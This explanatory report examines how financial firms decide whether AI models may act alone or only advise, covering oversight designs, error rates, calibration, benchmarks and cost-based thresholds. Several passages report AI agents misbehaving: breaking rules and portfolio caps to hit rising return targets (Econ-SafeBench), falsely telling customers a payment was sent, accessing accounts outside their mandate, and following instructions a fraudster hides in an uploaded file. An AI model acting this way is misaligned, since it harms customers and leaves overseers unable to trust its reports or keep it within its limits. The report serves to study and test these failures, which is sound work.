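# Deciding whether a financial AI model may act alone or only advise

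## The choice between acting alone and advising

Banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms use AI models to judge loan applications, catch fraud, settle claims and place trades. A firm tests a model to learn roughly how often it errs, and must then decide how much authority to give it. Under autonomous deployment, the model's output takes effect without a person approving the individual case. Under decision support, the model recommends, and a person with authority to disagree makes each decision. Under selective automation, the model decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people according to a stated rule.

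Suppose a lender that makes three-year personal loans is deciding whether to let a model approve and refuse loans by itself. Its data team built the model to predict default and tested it on old loans. For the past six months, underwriters have seen the model's recommendations while making their decisions. The results look good. The underwriters agreed with the model nearly every time, and arrears on the new loans are slightly below last year's. A board member wants to know why the firm still pays people to accept the model's recommendations.

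Six months is a small part of a three-year loan's term, and near-total agreement could mean that the model is right or that the underwriters have stopped checking. Even if the model is good, the lender still has to specify which decisions may take effect before a person reviews them, and who can stop the wrong ones.

Banks delegate to people in a similar way, giving junior underwriters a lending limit and traders a position limit for much the same reasons. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that neither delegation nor the risk that an agent's aims drift from its principal's began with AI, according to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

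### Who can stop an error, and when

Six designs cover most of the range.

| Design | Who can stop an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The person who makes and carries out the decision | Before anything happens |
| A person approves each action | The approver | After the model has prepared the action, before it takes effect |
| The model acts after a delay | A reviewer who notices and vetoes | During the delay, and not afterwards |
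| Selective automation | A reviewer, but only for the cases that the model passes on | Before the action in those cases; too late in the others |
| The model acts and people audit samples | An auditor, who can correct the sampled cases and suspend the model | Days or weeks after the action |
| Full autonomy | Nobody with that job; perhaps a customer who complains | Once the harm shows |

Advice and approval both leave the final decision to a person, but they differ in how much work that person does. An underwriter who receives advice still has to write the offer, while one who approves an offer that is already written can send it with one click.

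Delaying an action so that someone can veto it is quite different from requiring approval, because the action goes ahead if that person is ill or too busy to review it, whereas an action that needs approval would wait. If a bank holds large outgoing transfers for four hours so that staff can cancel them, the safeguard depends on having enough staff to review the transfers during those four hours.

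Auditing samples afterwards works when the firm can undo the errors the auditor finds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the company Dayos's own account of doing this in IT support, not finance. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, now go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer checks a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must sign off the agent's proposed fix, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. A review every two weeks is soon enough to correct a wrong password reset but would be useless for a payment to a fraudster.

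Even fully autonomous models usually have automatic limits, such as a cap on daily lending or a circuit breaker that halts trading after a set loss. These limit the total damage but cannot identify individual bad loans.

Regulators divide the range a little differently. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA has four levels, from a person approving every action to a person merely observing. The last level on both scales covers firms that audit carefully as well as firms that barely check, and neither scale has a separate level for the timed veto. The distinctions these scales omit matter a good deal to a firm choosing a design, because they determine whether anyone can still recover the money.

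The phrase "human in the loop" is even less helpful. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, found that computer scientists mostly use it for people who help to train a system, while the European Commission uses it for human intervention in every decision cycle, which it considers neither possible nor desirable. The study also describes firms that add a person as a formality, who then approves whatever the system recommends. A lender that does this is in effect letting the system act alone, and the European Court of Justice has reasoned in a similar way about automated credit decisions.

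### False approvals, false refusals and the threshold between them

A false approval is a loan that the lender granted but should have refused, and a false refusal is the reverse. The same terms apply to payments and trades.

Many papers call these errors Type I and Type II, but they don't all use the labels the same way. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a starting hypothesis that is true. It is therefore a false refusal if the starting hypothesis is that the applicant will repay, and a false approval if the starting hypothesis is that the applicant will default. Anyone who carries an error rate between papers with different starting hypotheses may confuse the expensive error with the cheap one.

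How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of bad cases among all cases, so a vendor's accuracy figure from one product can be nearly meaningless for another. Suppose a model catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If it screens 100,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, it blocks 90 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so about eleven in twelve blocked payments are honest. If a model with the same rates screens 100,000 loan applications, of which 5,000 would end in default, it refuses 4,500 future defaulters and 950 people who would have repaid, so roughly five in six refusals are correct. These figures are invented, but real fraud is rare enough for the contrast to hold.

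Credit models usually return a predicted risk, say 7%, rather than a yes or no. The lender picks a decision threshold and refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above it. If the lender lowers the threshold from 10% to 6%, it will stop more loans that would have gone bad but also turn away more people who would have repaid, even though the model hasn't changed. Nobody can therefore interpret "a false approval rate of 2%" without knowing the threshold, and choosing the threshold is a business decision about which error is worse.

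A threshold also works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases scored at 5%, for example, about 5% should go bad. A model can rank applicants in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If 8% of the applicants scored at 5% default, a lender with a threshold of 6% is approving people it meant to refuse, and nobody will spot the problem in any single file. An underwriter who weighs the score with other evidence might correct some of that error, but an automatic rule would approve all of these applicants.

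### What makes a setting high-stakes

The size of the possible loss is important, but a large loss that the firm can reverse the next morning may matter less than a small one that it can't. IMDA lists reversibility and the domain's tolerance for error among the factors that determine how severe a failure is. It also notes that actions become hard to undo once they trigger later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Many actions in finance trigger obligations of this kind.

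Speed matters because a person can't step in if the system acts too quickly. The number of people affected matters because a careless underwriter harms only the applicants they handle, while a fault in a model affects every similar applicant until someone notices. And some of the people harmed never chose the system. A loan applicant may have chosen the lender but not the model, and a pension saver whose fund loses value in a machine-driven sell-off chose neither the trading firms nor their models.

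These features come apart when one compares actual decisions.

A lender has hours or days to decide on a loan, so a person could review a refusal, and the applicant can appeal or go elsewhere. But the lender almost never learns that someone it turned away would have repaid. A wrongly refused applicant may have to go without a car and lose a job as a result. A false approval can cost the lender most of the money lent, and the lender finds out only months later.

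A bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether to block a card payment, which is too little time for a person to approve the decision. These decisions affect huge numbers of people, but a wrong block usually does little harm, and the customer often undoes it within minutes by confirming the purchase on a phone.

With an instant transfer, wrongly stopping a payment is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. The bank can release a stopped transfer later, though the delay may still harm a customer who is due to complete a house purchase that afternoon. Money sent to a fraudster can leave the receiving account almost at once. A bank could therefore reasonably let its model stop transfers alone but require a person to release any that look suspicious. Whether the model may act alone is a separate question for each action it can take.

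A market order binds the other side as soon as it executes. The firm can get out only by trading back at the current price, and a fast system can build up a large position before anyone reads the first alert. Placing an order is also the decision with the widest reach beyond the firm. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. Members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank runs with the FCA, noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures across firms even when the underlying models differ, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

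Mills expects retail finance to settle on tiers, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or material to a customer's outcome. That seems right as a starting point, but it gives less guidance on trading, where each order may look routine and the damage comes from the orders' combined effect.

### Scores and chains of actions

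So far the model has mostly been a scoring model, which takes in facts about a case and returns a number that the firm's own rule turns into a decision. A fixed scoring model normally gives the same number for the same inputs, and the firm can count its errors case by case.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out actions through software tools. Given a loan application, it might read the uploaded bank statements, query a credit bureau, run a scoring model, email the applicant for a missing payslip, write up the file and release the funds. Any of these steps can go wrong, and an early mistake can carry into later steps. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. An agent can also fail in ways a scoring model can't, such as emailing one customer's documents to another or following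 an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded file. Mills points out that language models may also give different answers to similar questions, which is awkward for a firm that has to explain why it treated two customers differently.

A firm gives a scoring model authority through a threshold and the rule attached to it. Authority therefore means something different for an agent. For agents, IMDA separates action-space, which is what an agent's tools and permissions let it do, from autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A firm can set the two independently. For example, it can let an agent plan its own work but only read records, so the agent cannot pay anyone. An agent with access to the payment system can do serious damage even if it follows a fixed script.

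### How much financial AI now acts without a person

The newest official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA that appeared on 26 October 2026. Of 196 responding firms, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for those 105:

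| What the firm reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that can execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy and limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% that made the headlines amounts to about two firms. The 46% is arguably more interesting, because an agent that executes actions within set rules may well be acting with no person approving each case, which is autonomous deployment, however narrow the rules. Those agents mostly do low-stakes work, and the most common types were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

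Large trading firms appear to have the same restriction. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. Algorithms have executed orders at firms like these for many years, so the restriction presumably applies to choosing trades, not executing them.

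The firms in the survey reported on themselves and do not represent the whole sector. Counting firms also hides differences in scale: the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The previous survey, in 2024, also has a 2% figure, but the two don't show a trend because the 2024 survey counted use cases of AI in general, while the 2026 breakdown covers only agents. In 2024, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 2026 figure of 2% understates how much finance already leaves to machines, because it excludes conventional models such as a fraud model that blocks thousands of card payments a day without human approval.

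Estimates of how common autonomous AI is in finance can vary widely with the definition of autonomy. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to Banking Dive. The 93% and the regulators' 2% could both be accurate if the Alliance counted any freedom to act and the regulators counted only broad freedom.

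## Measuring the errors that matter for the decision

The card-fraud model from the earlier example catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it classifies 98.99% of payments correctly. A model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so a bank that chose by accuracy would prefer it even though it catches no fraud.

Accuracy weights all payments equally, and nearly all payments are honest. The bank learns more by counting the false alarms for each fraud caught. In the earlier example, the model blocked 999 honest payments and 90 fraudulent ones, or about 11 false alarms per fraud caught. Catching every fraud would only lower that ratio to about 10, while cutting the share of honest payments flagged from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 1.1.

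### Both errors at the threshold the firm will use

Loans show the same problem in a milder form. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained a default model on loans that the American online lender Lending Club made from 2007 to 2016, and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Of these, 15.75% ended in default. If a lender had refused everyone with a predicted risk of 23% or more, the results would have been:

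| What happened to the loan | Model would approve | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 31,102 | 16,342 (false refusals) |
| Defaulted | 3,118 (false approvals) | 5,749 |

The model is right about 65% of these loans, whereas approving everybody would have been right about 84%. But approving everybody also means accepting 8,867 bad loans instead of 3,118. With the model, the share of bad loans among those approved falls from 15.75% to about 9%. In exchange, the lender refuses 39% of applicants, and roughly three in four of the people it refuses would have repaid. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs, but at least the lender can now see the trade. (All of these were loans that Lending Club had granted, so the table is silent on applicants it had turned away.)

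These figures hold only for one threshold and one mix of applicants. In 2017, when 23% of the loans defaulted, about 35% of the people the model would have refused were real defaulters. In 2018 that share fell to 26%, although the model separated good borrowers from bad ones just as well in both years. Fewer people were defaulting, so a larger share of the refusals were mistakes. A firm that applies last year's error figures to a new market or a better economy can misjudge what share of refusals will be mistakes, even if the model hasn't changed.

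### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Halving every score a model produces leaves the applicants in the same order, so a test that checks only the order cannot detect that the probabilities are now wrong.

The most common test of this kind is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Tiwari's model has an AUC of 0.71, which is respectable for this kind of data, but its raw scores were off by about 29 percentage points on average. This figure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester sorts the loans into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share that defaulted, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of loans in the band. Tiwari had given defaults more weight in training because they were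 the minority, which tends to push raw scores up.

Tiwari then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a more realistic probability. One applicant's 90% became 61%, and the average gap fell to about 6 points. Because the curve keeps applicants in the same order, the AUC stayed the same.

An average error of six points is still large when the threshold is 23%, and it covers all scores, whereas the lender mostly needs to know the error near the threshold. If applicants scored at 2% default at a rate of 4%, the lender approves them either way, but if those scored at 21% default at a rate of 27%, it approves loans it meant to refuse. The lender should take the loans scored between, say, 20% and 26% and count how many went bad, though such a narrow band may hold too few loans for a firm answer. In Tiwari's case, the remaining error probably overstates risk, because the curve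 was fitted to the years before 2018, when default rates were higher. The lender would then refuse some 2018 applicants it meant to approve.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gave every 2018 applicant a risk of 15.75% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't tell risky applicants from safe ones. The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. Giving everyone the same 15.75% would score about 0.1327. Tiwari's raw scores got 0.2157, and the calibrated ones got 0.1273, which is 4% better than that baseline. Tiwari reports this comparison, and anyone buying a credit model should ask the vendor for the same one.

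### Errors by amount and by customer group

Suppose a fraud model catches 90 frauds of £50 each and misses ten of £2,000 each. It has caught 90% of the frauds by count but only 18% by value. This could happen in practice because fraudsters have good reason to make large thefts look ordinary. A firm should therefore calculate each error rate by value as well as by count, and examine the largest errors individually.

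In Tiwari's test, the loans that the model would have wrongly refused were larger on average than those it would have rightly approved, so a count of these errors understates how much good business the lender would turn away. The defaulters it missed had lower interest rates and less debt relative to income than the ones it caught. They looked safe on paper, and an underwriter with the same file might well have approved them too.

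Averages can also hide how a model treats particular groups of customers. If a lender wrongly refuses 5% of 9,000 good applicants in one group and 20% of 1,000 in another, its overall rate is 6.5%, which is close to the larger group's rate but less than a third of the smaller group's. A firm can reveal such differences by measuring both error types, and calibration, separately for each group, but it often then runs into a conflict that better modelling will not remove.

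Suppose a model gives applicants either a 5% or a 20% chance of default, and both scores are exactly right for two groups. The lender refuses everyone who scores 20%, which is a fifth of applicants in group A and half in group B. Among people who would have repaid, the lender then refuses 17% in group A and 46% in group B, because four out of five people with the high score would have repaid and a larger share of group B gets that score. When groups default at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't be equally calibrated for both and also make errors at equal rates in both. The lender has to measure the gaps in calibration and error rates and decide which one it can defend.

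Error measurement also has to compare the right groups. Tiwari compared results by employment length, home ownership, loan term and whether the lender had verified the borrower's income, but warns that this is not a formal fairness assessment. This kind of comparison can show where the model performs poorly without showing how it treats women or older applicants.

### When the error is an action

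An agent's errors are harder to count because it may take dozens of actions for one customer. A firm should count errors per action and per finished task, with a separate count for each kind of error.

| Error | What a tester compares |
|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The account that received the money and the account in the customer's instruction |
| Wrong amount | The sum that left the account and the sum instructed, including payments the agent made twice |
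| Action outside the mandate | Every tool call, including those that only read data, and the agent's written limits |
| False report of completion | The agent's message to the customer and the bank's own records |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also lists wrong information and misread intentions among the failures that matter in customer service. Misread intentions are hard to test for, because an agent may pay the right amount to the right account and still do something the customer didn't want.

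Tests of banking agents usually compare the final state of a database with the correct one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a benchmark of this kind with 97 tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. When the paper appeared in July 2026, published success rates for leading models were around 25% on a single attempt, and about 40% even when the agent received the relevant documents at the start.

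A check of the final state will catch a wrong payee or amount. However, it scores an agent that failed and admitted it the same as one that failed and told the customer the money had been sent, even though a misled customer may not discover the problem for a week. It will also pass an agent that accessed a stranger's account before making the correct payment.

An agent's steps can vary a lot even when its decision doesn't. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran financial agents repeatedly on the same cases, with 570 replays in the main experiment. Their decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, but their sequences of tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed only 45–52% of the time. Much of that variation may be harmless, such as looking up a balance before an address instead of after it. But some runs may skip an identity check, and a firm that logs only decisions won't detect this.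 Even consistent tool calls are weak evidence that an agent performs the necessary checks. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a repeated run, the records still agreed perfectly, so an agent that always skips a check looks as consistent as one that always performs it.

A test set also needs cases in which the agent should refuse. The 700-document banking benchmark consists of legitimate requests, so an agent scores well by completing them. *FraudBench* (2026) uses callers who try to get the agent to do something unsafe, and success may mean refusing or passing the case to a person. A bank needs both kinds of test, because an agent that does whatever a caller wants would never wrongly refuse an honest customer but would also do what fraudsters ask.

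### Repeated runs and long tasks

A language model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a firm that runs each test task once may not be able to distinguish an agent that always fails at certain tasks from one that occasionally fails at any task. Suppose agent A always succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other ten, while agent B has a 90% chance of success at every task. Both average 90%. If the firm runs every task eight times and counts only tasks that succeed all eight times, A still scores 90% but B scores about 43%. This stricter measure is called pass^k, where k is the number of runs, and it is the main measure in the benchmark that *Learning on the Job* uses. The distinction matters for selective automation because the firm can find A's ten bad tasks and give them to people, but it can't do this with B, which may fail at any task.

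Errors also build up within a task. If the earlier example had 20 independent steps instead of ten, each still with a 99% success rate, the chance of completing the task without an error would fall from about 90% to about 82%. To complete 99% of these 20-step tasks correctly, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or about one error in 2,000 steps.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads an invoice may also get the next five steps wrong. When errors cluster in some tasks, more of the other tasks have none. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. That range is too wide to base the decision on, so the firm has to run complete tasks and count how many are done correctly.

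### Agents with a target to hit

An agent can carry out every step competently and still break a rule because the rule keeps it from reaching its target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) introduces Econ-SafeBench, a benchmark for this failure. Its 828 cases cover five scenarios: portfolio management, market making, financial advice and credit, wage setting, and pricing on online platforms. The agents act through tools, so a tester can compare the trade they place or the wage they set with a legal or institutional limit.

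All eight models broke rules. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate, at 8.5% of its actions, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. Most of the others fell between 24% and 29%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached 40.6%. A bank would need to break these totals down by area before using them, because the worst results came from wage setting and platform pricing, which aren't financial services. In portfolio management, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 each broke a rule in only 0.3% of their actions. But GLM-5's violation rate was 41.7% in the privacy cases, so a wealth manager who chose it for its low total could see far more violations than expected.

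Any lender can copy the method used in some of the discrimination cases. Two loan applicants have identical finances but live in cities of different tiers, and the system suggests different interest rates for them. When a user asked the agent to keep the unequal rates, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never did, o3-mini did in 42% of its actions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always did.

The violation rates leave out cases in which the agent took no action. In one group of market-making cases about disclosure, GLM-5 did nothing 92% of the time. Its violation rate there is 33% under the published method, 6% if inaction counts as compliance, and 94% if it counts as a violation. A firm should report inaction separately, because someone still has to deal with those cases.

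In cases with a cap on how much of a fund could go into one asset, no model broke the cap when a user asked it to. But when the agents had a return target and nobody mentioned breaking the cap, GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92% of its actions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 94%. A bank that tested these models only by asking them to break the cap would have missed these violations.

Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier ones, and raised the performance target every ten periods. In portfolio management, every model complied fully for the first ten periods. The average violation rate was then 87.5% over the next ten and 84% over the last ten. In matching runs with a fixed target, no model broke a rule. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, the safest models in the single cases, had violation rates of 100% and 90% as soon as the target rose. The models complied for longer in wage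 setting, where all eight paid at least the legal minimum for the first 20 periods. Five paid less in the last ten, but GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and one other model never did.

The portfolio test is harsh, because after the target first rose, no permitted trade could reach it, and a model could follow the rules only by missing the target. The collapse was sudden partly because the target rises in steps. All eight models are also older than those that now lead finance benchmarks. Still, managers do set targets that nobody can meet within the rules, and a pilot during an easy quarter would not show how an agent responds to one. A firm should test its agent against the targets it will face, and then against some it cannot meet within the rules.

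### Finance benchmarks and what they leave out

Published benchmarks are a reasonable way to shortlist models. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a set of questions a junior analyst might have to answer from company filings, Gemini 4 Argon led on 29 October 2026 with 65.40%. That score allows partial credit, but an answer gets nothing if it misses a fact the graders consider essential. The best score is lower when an answer must pass every check, though Vals AI's page lists it as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. The leading scores also vary by type of work, from 84.8% for analysing earnings to 34.5% for building financial models.

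The benchmark involves no payments, trades, loan applicants or fraudsters, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can safely move money. Vals AI has since replaced it with version 2.1. On 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Vals Index* with 70.06%, but the index combines finance with coding, legal and tax work.

Average scores also don't show how bad the worst answers are. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded financial models built by people and by AI agents. People averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The experts judged that one of the models built by people, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's would have to be rebuilt from scratch. A firm that plans to have staff correct an agent's work should give that count a lot of weight, because starting again can take longer than doing the job without the agent.

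### Testing the whole system

Vals AI gives every model the same tools, which makes the comparison fair. But a bank's system will have its own data feeds, tools and threshold, and people will read some of its output. Any of these can change the error rate.

The software around a model sometimes improves its performance. The software company Tidalwave tested Claude 4.5 on questions that mortgage loan officers ask, first alone and then inside Tidalwave's own assistant. The *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 71.4 for the model alone and 84.2 for the model inside the assistant. Tidalwave was testing its own product, and the test covered answers to questions, not lending decisions. But the result shows that a bank could underrate a system by relying on its model's leaderboard score.

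Errors can also come from the data feeds and tools the model uses, and testing the model alone would not find them. A credit bureau's feed may deliver last month's data, or a payment tool may time out after sending the money, so the agent tries again and pays twice.

Testing each part separately helps to locate faults, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole system. Tiwari tested the full prototype on one applicant. Besides its credit model, the prototype has a component that chooses a tool for each question, which chose correctly in 43 of 45 test cases, and another that searches for the relevant passage of lending policy, which ranked the right passage first in about 93% of queries. If a case needs both components and their errors are independent, both will work about 89% of the time. That figure doesn't account for errors in the credit score.

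A bank should replay past cases through the complete system in a copy of its live environment, with the real threshold and limits in place, and measure how much money would have been gained or lost. It should repeat the test with a data feed missing or a tool failing. The limits matter because an agent that keeps trying to exceed a trade cap causes much less harm if the order system rejects those trades, although the bank would still want to know how often it tries.

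When people approve the model's recommendations, the relevant error rate is the share of decisions that are still wrong after their review. The bank can measure this only by testing the model and the reviewers together.

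## Putting a cost on each kind of error

At the 23% threshold in Tiwari's test, the lender avoids 5,749 defaults but loses 16,342 good loans. That beats approving everybody only if a default costs the lender more than about 2.8 times as much as a lost good loan. Whether the same model makes or loses money could therefore differ between lenders.

A firm can set out its possible gains and losses in a cost matrix, a table with a row for each decision and a column for each true outcome. The matrix below uses illustrative figures for a £12,000 loan. Each figure is the change from the lender's position before it decided.

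| Decision | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Gain of £1,000: £800 margin on this loan and £200 expected from later ones | Loss of £9,000: £10,000 of unpaid principal, less £1,800 recovered, plus £800 for collection and complaints |
| Refuse | £0 | £0 |

The cost of each error is the difference between the two cells in its column, which is £1,000 for a false refusal (first column) and £9,000 for a false approval (second column).

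It is easy to count the same money twice. If someone enters the same £1,000 as a gain from approving a good borrower and as a loss from refusing one, a false refusal appears to cost £2,000. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the standard reference on this subject, recommends measuring every cell of the cost matrix from the same starting point. He found an inconsistency in the matrix published with a well-known set of German credit data, which charges 5 for approving a bad applicant, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for either correct decision. Under that matrix, four good loans cost 0 and one case of each kind costs 6, a difference of 6. In reality, a lender would gain 4 from the four good loans and lose 4 on the mixed cases, a difference of 8. The error doesn't change which applicants the lender should approve, because the difference between approving and refusing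 is still 5 for a bad applicant and 1 for a good one, but it would distort a comparison between two years with different applicants.

The cell for loans that default takes the most work to fill in. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Shams and Nguyen calculated the profit on car loans as the present value of the borrower's payments plus any recovery after default, minus the initial investment. Among loans whose full term fell within their data, about 31% defaulted, yet the average profit was still about 28% of the money invested. Interest rates averaged 19%, and the risk of default peaked about two years into a loan, so many defaulters had presumably paid back much of what they owed before they stopped. *Cost-Sensitive Stacking* (2023) instead sets the loss at 75% of the credit line for every defaulter in one of its datasets. That shortcut is reasonable for researchers, but a lender with its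 own payment records can estimate the loss more accurately.

That matrix also omits complaints, compensation and penalties, so a lender that copies it will count them as zero. Penalties are hard to include because regulators usually fine a lender for a pattern of bad decisions rather than for a single loan.

A card payment needs different entries:

| Decision | Payment is honest | Payment is fraudulent |
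|---|---|---|
| Let through | The bank earns its fee | The bank refunds the amount, handles the dispute and may lose the customer |
| Block | The bank pays to contact the customer, loses the fee if the sale falls through, and may lose the customer | The bank pays to contact the customer, but may prevent further fraud |

Researchers often fill in only part of this table. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) set the cost of a missed fraud at the full payment amount and add a fixed handling cost for every blocked payment, legitimate or not. They assign no cost to the fee or the customer's annoyance, though they say a firm could add one for the annoyance. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes other work that prices a false alarm at the cost of contacting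 the cardholder.

The cost of losing a customer is harder to estimate. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) suggests multiplying the customer's assets by the share of customers who leave soon after a wrong block. A bank can take that share from its own records, but it should subtract the share of similar customers who leave without being blocked. It should also replace the customer's assets with its expected profit on the customer, which is much smaller. Customers also leave after missed fraud. In *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), 10 of 150 victims said they had switched bank or card issuer afterwards.

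### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose an applicant will default with probability p. If the lender approves, the expected cost of error is p × C(false approval). If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false refusal). The lender should approve when

p × C(false approval) < (1 − p) × C(false refusal).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives

p × [C(false approval) + C(false refusal)] < C(false refusal),

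and dividing by the bracket gives

p < C(false refusal) / [C(false approval) + C(false refusal)].

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With costs of £9,000 and £1,000, it is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. At a risk of 6%, approving has an expected cost of £540 and refusing £940, so the lender approves. At 15%, the figures are £1,350 and £850, so it refuses, even though the applicant would probably have repaid. Elkan notes that a bank may likewise rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

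The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Tiwari's 23% threshold would suit a lender for which a false approval costs about 3.3 times as much as a false refusal.

The rule depends on three assumptions. The first is that p is calibrated. If it isn't, the lender can instead find the threshold by trial. *SecureBank* (2025) tries every distinct score in a validation set as the threshold, keeps the one with the lowest cost, and applies it once to separate test data. This can work with uncalibrated scores, as long as higher scores still mean higher risk. But *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that when a model has the wrong form, the best solution changes with the cost ratio. A lender whose costs change may therefore need to refit its model as well as move the threshold.

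The lender must also know the costs, and its decision on one case must not alter the costs or risks of another. This independence assumption fails when a thief tests a stolen card with a small payment before making a large one. According to the 2020 survey, measuring the cost of fraud by transaction value alone can miss these early payments.

It also fails when loans compete for the same money. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes that a lender that refuses one customer will lend the money to another, who may also default. Suppose the replacement has a 5% risk of default. The lender expects to make £500 on the replacement (95% of £1,000 minus 5% of £9,000), so it should approve the first applicant only if it expects to make more on that loan. This lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%. A lender with enough money to fund both applicants should keep the 10% threshold.

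### When the amount at stake varies

If the costs of both errors grow in proportion to the loan, the threshold is the same for loans of any size. Card payments are different because contacting a customer costs about the same whether the payment is €50 or €5,000. Under Höppner and colleagues' matrix, the threshold for blocking a payment is the handling cost divided by the payment amount. If handling costs €10, a bank should block a €1,000 payment once the risk of fraud exceeds 1%. At a risk of 10%, letting the payment through has an expected cost of €100, compared with €10 for blocking it.

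For large payments this threshold becomes very low, and the bank stops a lot of honest customers. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, which describes a system in use at Amazon, object to weighing risk by price alone for this reason. They add the profit margin and a friction cost, meaning the future business or compensation that a wrongly stopped customer costs the firm. Their threshold is

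(margin + handling cost + friction cost) / (margin + fraud loss + friction cost).

The table applies both formulas with a handling cost of €10 and a friction cost of €20. The merchant loses 90% of the price to fraud, while the card issuer refunds everything.

| Payment | Handling cost only | Merchant with a 10% margin | Card issuer with a 1.75% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| €500 | 2% | 15% | 7% |
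| €5,000 | 0.2% | 11% | 2.3% |

The merchant and the issuer can reasonably disagree about whether to block the same €5,000 payment, because the merchant earns far more than the issuer if the payment is legitimate. A bank that buys a fraud model tuned for online shops should therefore reset the model's threshold before letting it block any payments.

A test at the Spanish bank BBVA shows that the cost of errors depends on the size of the payments as well as the number of errors. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) compared their new model with the bank's existing system on 1.85 million transactions. Both caught about 89% of frauds. The new model raised 53,592 false alarms and the existing system 289,124, but the new model's total cost was higher (€678,283 against €444,560) because it missed larger frauds. The researchers then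 multiplied each predicted risk by the payment amount and chose a new threshold. This reduced the number of missed frauds by only a tenth, but their cost by 89%. False alarms rose to 133,254, while the total cost fell to €255,066.

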